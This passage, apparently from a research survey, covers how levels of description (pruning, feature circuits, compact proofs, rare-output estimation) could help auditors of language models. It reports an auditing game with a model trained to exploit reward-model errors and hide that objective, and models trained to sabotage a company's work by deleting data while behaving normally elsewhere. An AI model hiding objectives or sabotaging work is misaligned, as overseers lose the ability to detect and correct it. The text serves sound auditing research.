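| 30% | 9.86 to 10.02 | 63.38% to 63.72% |

Deleting nearly a third of the weights lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. This fits earlier findings. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Jaiswal and colleagues reported in 2023 that one can remove the smallest 30% to 50% of weights from pretrained transformers without retraining, but that performance collapses beyond a sharp threshold.

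Quantization also discards detail, by storing numbers with fewer digits. Rounding usually changes every weight a little, and a network can tolerate many of these small errors. But according to Subramanian and colleagues, Dettmers and colleagues found in 2022 that a few activation dimensions with unusually large values are critical for preserving a quantized model's quality, so treating every dimension alike would be risky.

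Fine-tuning can also succeed with very few trainable parameters. Subramanian and colleagues raised OLMo-1B's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 61% to 67% with a LoRA update containing 0.16% as many parameters as the model. They also cite 2026 work in which Morris and colleagues improved a model's reasoning by training as few as 13 parameters. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to describe an update compactly, but more worrying for auditors, because they suggest that even a tiny change can matter.

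These results are compatible with the damage described earlier if most details are unimportant for most tasks and a few are essential. Whether researchers notice the loss of an essential detail depends on what they measure. The pruning comparison uses perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy, both averaged over many examples. If a model used some skill on one question in 500, losing it entirely would lower average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. This is less than the drop at 30% pruning, which the researchers would call a success. The loss of a safety behaviour that matters on one prompt in 10,000 would be almost undetectable in such averages.

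Removing two weights from OLMo-7B multiplied its perplexity by about 4,400, yet the model still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. On Winogrande, a test in which the model chooses between two possible words, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 62.3%. Such tests only require a model to rank the right answer above a few alternatives, which it can do fairly often even when it can no longer write sensible text. Someone who checked only Winogrande might have concluded that the two weights hardly mattered.

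### Four ways a scheme can fail

Greenspan and colleagues list four possible explanations for cases where discarding small components changes the observable. The explanations require different remedies, so it is important to tell them apart.

The analyst may have ordered the details along the wrong scale. Singular values seem to be the wrong scale for Pythia's up- and down-projection matrices, where the smallest tenth of the values mattered more than some groups of larger ones. Any cutoff that drops the smallest values therefore drops something more important than some of what it keeps. Dictionary size may also be the wrong scale in Gemma's middle layers, since adding entries did little to reduce the nonlinear error.

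Alternatively, the analyst may have chosen the right scale but the wrong cutoff. Pruning by weight size is probably the clearest case, since Jaiswal and colleagues could remove 30% to 50% of weights before performance collapsed. The analyst can fix a bad cutoff by removing less. If the only cutoff that works is one that keeps everything, the scale itself is probably wrong.

The measure of relevance may also be too crude for the computation. In OLMo-7B, a weight that seemed nearly irrelevant for choosing between two words was essential for predicting text, which requires accurate probabilities for thousands of possible tokens. The remedy is to measure relevance with a more demanding observable.

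The remaining possibility is what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant variable. It shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. A simplified description of a magnet gives it the energy

F(m) = −m² + um⁴

where m is the magnetization and u is positive. The energy is lowest when m² = 1/(2u), so m is 7.1 for u = 0.01 and 71 for u = 0.0001. In more than four dimensions, u shrinks toward zero at each step of renormalization, and it is tempting to drop it. But with u = 0 there is no lowest energy, and the magnetization grows without limit. The theory needs u no matter how small it becomes.

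No result described here clearly shows a dangerously irrelevant feature in a network. Showing one would require a coarse-graining procedure that shrinks the feature but otherwise works, and nobody has such a procedure for language models. The wolf preference is a loose analogue. It was weak under an empty prompt and strong under the training prompt, much as a variable can be irrelevant near one fixed point and relevant near another. BERT's smallest singular values are another candidate, because they seemed dispensable before fine-tuning and essential after it. In both cases, though, the simpler explanation is that the observable or the test conditions were too narrow. Greenspan and colleagues say that dangerously irrelevant features make the choice of observables especially important.

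### Testing the guarantee directly

Greenspan and colleagues suggest perturbing only the directions that count as irrelevant under a scheme, such as the tail of a spectrum, and checking that the observable stays within its tolerance. Most of the experiments above test only one such perturbation, deleting the discarded part. A fuller test would have four steps.

1. Choose X, ε, the cutoff and the range of allowed changes before seeing any results. Without a limit on the range, almost any network would fail, because a large enough change in nearly any direction will affect its output.
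2. Find pairs of inputs with similar coarse parts, and give one input the discarded part of the other. The resulting changes in X measure the average case. Using real activations avoids the problem that made random directions a misleading baseline for autoencoder errors.
3. Search for the worst case by following the gradient of X with respect to the discarded part, starting from many different points. Run the same search on the kept part and on randomly chosen sets of directions. If the discarded part moves X as easily as these do, the cutoff has not separated relevant from irrelevant detail.
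4. Repeat both measurements on other kinds of input, with different system prompts, and after fine-tuning. An analyst who tested the wolf-loving student only with an empty prompt would have missed most of the effect.

In the example with a and b, suppose ε is 0.5 and b may change by up to three standard deviations. Changing b by 3 shifts X by 15, so dropping b fails the test. If b were zero on all but one input in 10,000, swapping discarded parts between a few hundred inputs would probably miss the problem, but the gradient search would find it.

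The search could also find activations that no real input produces. These would not show that a prompt can trigger the failure, although a later change to the weights might make them reachable. An analyst interested only in prompts should search over inputs and require that the coarse part stay nearly the same. Searching over inputs is harder for a language model because tokens are discrete, so the search can't follow a gradient smoothly from one to another.

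A failed search gives only a lower limit on how far the discarded part can move X, since a better search might find a larger change. A strict upper limit would require a formal proof about the model.

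## What could levels of description give an auditor?

An auditor may need to explain why a model gave a particular output, search the model for an objective that nobody has described, or certify that some behaviour stays rare. A coarse level of description could make the explanation short enough to read, reduce the number of places to search, and let one proof or estimate cover many inputs. In the search task, unlike the other two, the auditor can't name the observable beforehand and so has no way to rank details by their effect on it.

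### Explaining one output

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, trace a single output back to the prompt. The researchers first train a dictionary of features that stands in for part of the network's computation. The graph's nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its edges show how much each one contributes directly to later features. Even after pruning, the graph can be too large to read, so the researchers group features with similar roles into larger nodes by hand. For example, when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, several features related to Texas can become one "Texas" node between "Dallas" and "Austin".

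An older method gives an idea of how much such a summary can leave out. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. For the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", the observable m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a feature is the change in m on one sentence when the feature takes the value it has on the other. The researchers estimated these effects from gradients and kept every feature above a threshold, along with nodes for whatever the sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct. They scored the resulting circuit C by its faithfulness:

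[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(C) is the average result when everything outside the circuit stays at its average value, m(∅) is the result when everything inside the circuit stays at its average value too, and m(M) is the full model's result. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. The circuit that Marks and colleagues examined most closely, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does", had 86 nodes. They summarised it in a few groups, including features that detect whether the subject is plural, detect the start of a clause, or promote one verb form. The diagram is easy to follow, but the circuit behind it has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance. They had set the threshold high to keep the number of nodes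 to annotate manageable, so the cutoff doesn't reflect a property of the network.

Grouping also loses the differences between members of a group. Suppose two features with nonnegative values f₁ and f₂ form one node, whose value is their sum. If the next node depends on 2f₁ + 2f₂, the sum is enough to calculate their contribution. If it depends on 3f₁ + f₂, a sum of 4 could contribute anything from 4 to 12. This isn't a problem in a graph for one prompt, where both values are known, but the same graph would give wrong predictions for other prompts. An automatic grouping method would therefore have to group features only when later nodes respond to them in nearly the same way, and check this by intervening on whole groups.

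Similar behaviour is not enough to justify a group. When Marks and colleagues clustered contexts automatically, one cluster consisted of places where Pythia predicts the word "to". One feature promoted "to" after words that can take an infinitive and another promoted it after the object of a verb or preposition, although the cluster looked like a single mechanism. An auditor who merged the two features would expect one intervention to switch off both.

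### Searching for something unknown

Feature circuits can also help find and remove a signal that a model should not be using. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses' biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The circuit behind its answers had 67 features. The researchers read examples of text that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched them off. The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced test set.

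| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Accuracy near 50% on gender means the classifier's answers carry almost no information about gender. Removing 55 neurons instead, even with the balanced labels to help choose them, brought profession accuracy only to 75.5%. Individual features were therefore a much better level than neurons for this task. However, the experiment was only a weak test of finding unknown problems, because the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew about the problem with gender.

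A dictionary for a large model may have a million entries instead of 67. If they formed a reliable tree, an auditor could inspect 1,000 groups and then the 1,000 members of one suspicious group, making 2,000 inspections instead of a million. This works only if the group's description reveals the dangerous feature. The description might not reveal a rare feature among 999 harmless ones, and absorption could put that feature in the wrong entry.

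The best-known test of such a search is a blind auditing game from 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Developers train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in imitation of human judges. The team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on synthetic documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide this. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new errors described in a news article in its prompt.

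The hidden objective is a good example of a level of abstraction. "Do whatever reward models score highly" is one variable, and it predicts what the model will do with recipes, computer code and medical questions, including in cases that the training never rewarded. An auditor who found only that the model adds chocolate to recipes would have described that behaviour correctly but couldn't use the description to predict the others.

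Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model and its training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The successful teams all found the small set of training documents about reward models, using tools such as sparse autoencoder features that were highly active on those documents and prompts designed to elicit what the model had learned.

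It is less clear how much the features contributed. The fastest team used them, but Marks and colleagues concluded that a simpler search, which compares numerical summaries of whole documents, could have found the same answer. They found other ways of using sparse autoencoders that beat this search. They caution that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because the documents stated the fictional errors outright. An objective that emerged from many weak influences in training would leave no such documents.

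In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes fitted to sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes fitted directly to the activations at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. One plausible reason is that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct some of the information the probes needed. The result is a good reason to prefer a linear probe on the activations when an auditor has labelled examples of what to detect. It is less relevant to searching for an unknown objective, where there are no labels and the autoencoder's features can suggest what to look for.

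Four teams and one model are also too few to rank methods. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors differ in skill and can't repeat a game once they know the answer, which is part of the case for automated auditors. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a version of the hidden-objective model and its data so that others could test methods on it. In 2026, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and used them in another blind game. These models did not learn to conceal the sabotage, but they generally behaved normally outside Anthropic's internal use, so an auditor had to test them in the right setting to see the sabotage.

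### Proving that a model performs well

A proof could cover inputs that no auditor has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a network makes such a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attended to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50, it receives about 93% of the attention when the other three are 47, but only about 53% when they are 49.

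A proof here is a calculation on the network's weights, together with an argument that the calculation's result can never exceed the true accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs. A shorter one relies on how the network's parts combine, which ensures that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on mixtures of them. Even shorter proofs use the mechanism, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers as if they were the most harmful one. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

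| Proof | Operations needed | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Tries only simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Uses the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Uses the mechanism, but bounds parts separately | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. A better mechanistic account leaves fewer of these numbers and allows a shorter proof. But the proof has to use worst-case values for whatever remains unexplained, which is why the guaranteed accuracy falls.

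The difference between the last two rows shows how this happens. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to the correct answer and another contributes −y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The total is z, so it is never below −0.1. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 from the first and −10.1 from the second, a total of −10.1, because it uses y = 0 for one part and y = 10 for the other. Someone who knows that both parts depend mainly on y can combine those terms first and recover the bound of −0.1. A trick of this kind doubled the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove.

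Errors with no known structure are harder to bound. A hundred errors of size 0.01 add up to 1 if they all point the same way, but typically to only about 0.1 if their signs are random. A strict proof has to allow for the larger total unless someone can show that the errors don't line up. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't accumulate across layers, which would be a serious obstacle in a model with 80 layers instead of one. They suggest that heuristic guarantees about the typical case might have to replace strict ones.

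A spectral gap did help in these networks. The matrix that determines attention between numbers had one singular value about 620 times larger than the next, so approximating it with a single direction lost very little. Proofs of the same kind tended to give tighter bounds for networks with a larger ratio. The gap comes from the trained weights, and the shorter proofs used the cutoff it suggests. This is probably the clearest case so far of a measured natural scale supporting a guarantee, but it involves toy networks whose task the researchers chose.

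*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them. An auditor with two coarse descriptions of the same network could turn each into a proof and compare the proofs' lengths and bounds. This would be fairer than asking which description looks more convincing, because details that a description omits automatically count against it.

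However, a bound on average accuracy is far too weak to certify that a behaviour is rare. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows failures on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the networks fail on only about 13,000. Even a proof of 99.9% accuracy would allow one failure per thousand inputs, so an auditor couldn't use it to rule out failures that occur once in a billion.

### Estimating how rare an output is

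An auditor who can't prove a bound may still be able to estimate the probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and chose output tokens that the models produced with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They knew the true probabilities from 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to see most of these outputs even once.

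Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change. If 10% of the new samples produce the output, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times more likely under the new distribution than under the original, the estimate is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million. One version adjusts each token's probability independently. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

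The alternative is to extrapolate from activations. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. Combining every a with every b turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the output, without having to find an actual input that does.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. The table gives average scores.

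| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every output | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Fitting a Gaussian to the outputs | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but it depends on finding inputs that trigger the behaviour, which could be nearly impossible if a model misbehaved only on seeing a particular password. Wu and Hilton compare this with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, though anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. Methods that extrapolate from activations may therefore be more useful to auditors in the long run, even though they did worse here.

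Quadratic logit decomposition is also the method that a good coarse variable might help most. Its performance stopped improving when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, which suggests that it is limited by its assumption that the two parts are independent. Suppose the rare output requires both parts to be extreme, and that either part can be extreme only in a context that makes up 1% of inputs. Within that context, each part is extreme 10% of the time, independently of the other. Overall, each part is extreme on one input in 1,000, so the method would estimate a probability of one in a million for both together. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. An auditor who knew which inputs belonged to the context could make separate estimates inside and outside it, and combine them to get the right answer. The context would meet the mediation condition for a natural latent,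 because the parts are independent once it is known.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise a different part of the experiment, the adjustment Wu and Hilton made to each method's estimates before scoring. The adjustment used a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. Wu and Hilton made it partly because many estimates were zero and would otherwise have had an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

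They also propose a new estimator, which approaches the rare output in stages. If each of nine stages keeps a tenth of the samples from the one before, the final probability is one in a billion, though no single stage involves a rare event. The estimator applies this process to activations, using a fitted model of their usual distribution. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that an auditor worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer.

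All of these estimates are for single output tokens, with input tokens drawn independently, but auditors usually worry about long sequences of actions in response to ordinary text. The estimates also hold only for the chosen distribution of inputs, and an attacker would choose a different one.

### The tools that the research programme proposes

Greenspan and colleagues want to build a toy model of renormalization and a general renormalization tool, which would bring these tasks closer to a theory of scale. Their plan follows the history of sparse autoencoders, where researchers first studied superposition in toy networks and then built a tool for real ones. The toy model would explain how features combine and become coarser in a simple setting, probably with synthetic data whose hierarchy is known. Ideally, they would also prove a limit on how much fine detail can affect a safety-relevant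 behaviour. The general tool would extract descriptions of a real model at several resolutions, and they hope it would eventually be more faithful than sparse autoencoders and depend less on arbitrary choices.

Neither the toy model nor the general tool existed in February 2026. Greenspan and colleagues identified only possible components, including Brill's software for generating hierarchical data, Lin's work on the tangent kernel, Berman and Stapleton's study of tokenisation, and a forthcoming sparse autoencoder that represents hierarchies with probabilities. They also acknowledged that the general tool may require too much compute to run on the largest models.

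None of the audits above used a natural scale measured in the model. The researchers who explained Pythia's grammar chose a threshold that kept annotation manageable, and the teams in the hidden-objective game used features from a dictionary whose size an analyst had chosen. The spectral gap in the compact proofs comes closest to such a scale, but those proofs concern accuracy on a toy task.

The model that Sheshadri and colleagues released would allow a direct test. Some auditors, human or automated, could receive features grouped at a level identified by a gap or a stable clustering, while others received the same features in an equal number of arbitrary groups. If the first set of auditors found the objective more often or with fewer inspections, the measured level would be useful in practice. The comparison should include a plain search of the training data, since that might have been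 enough to find the objective in the original game.
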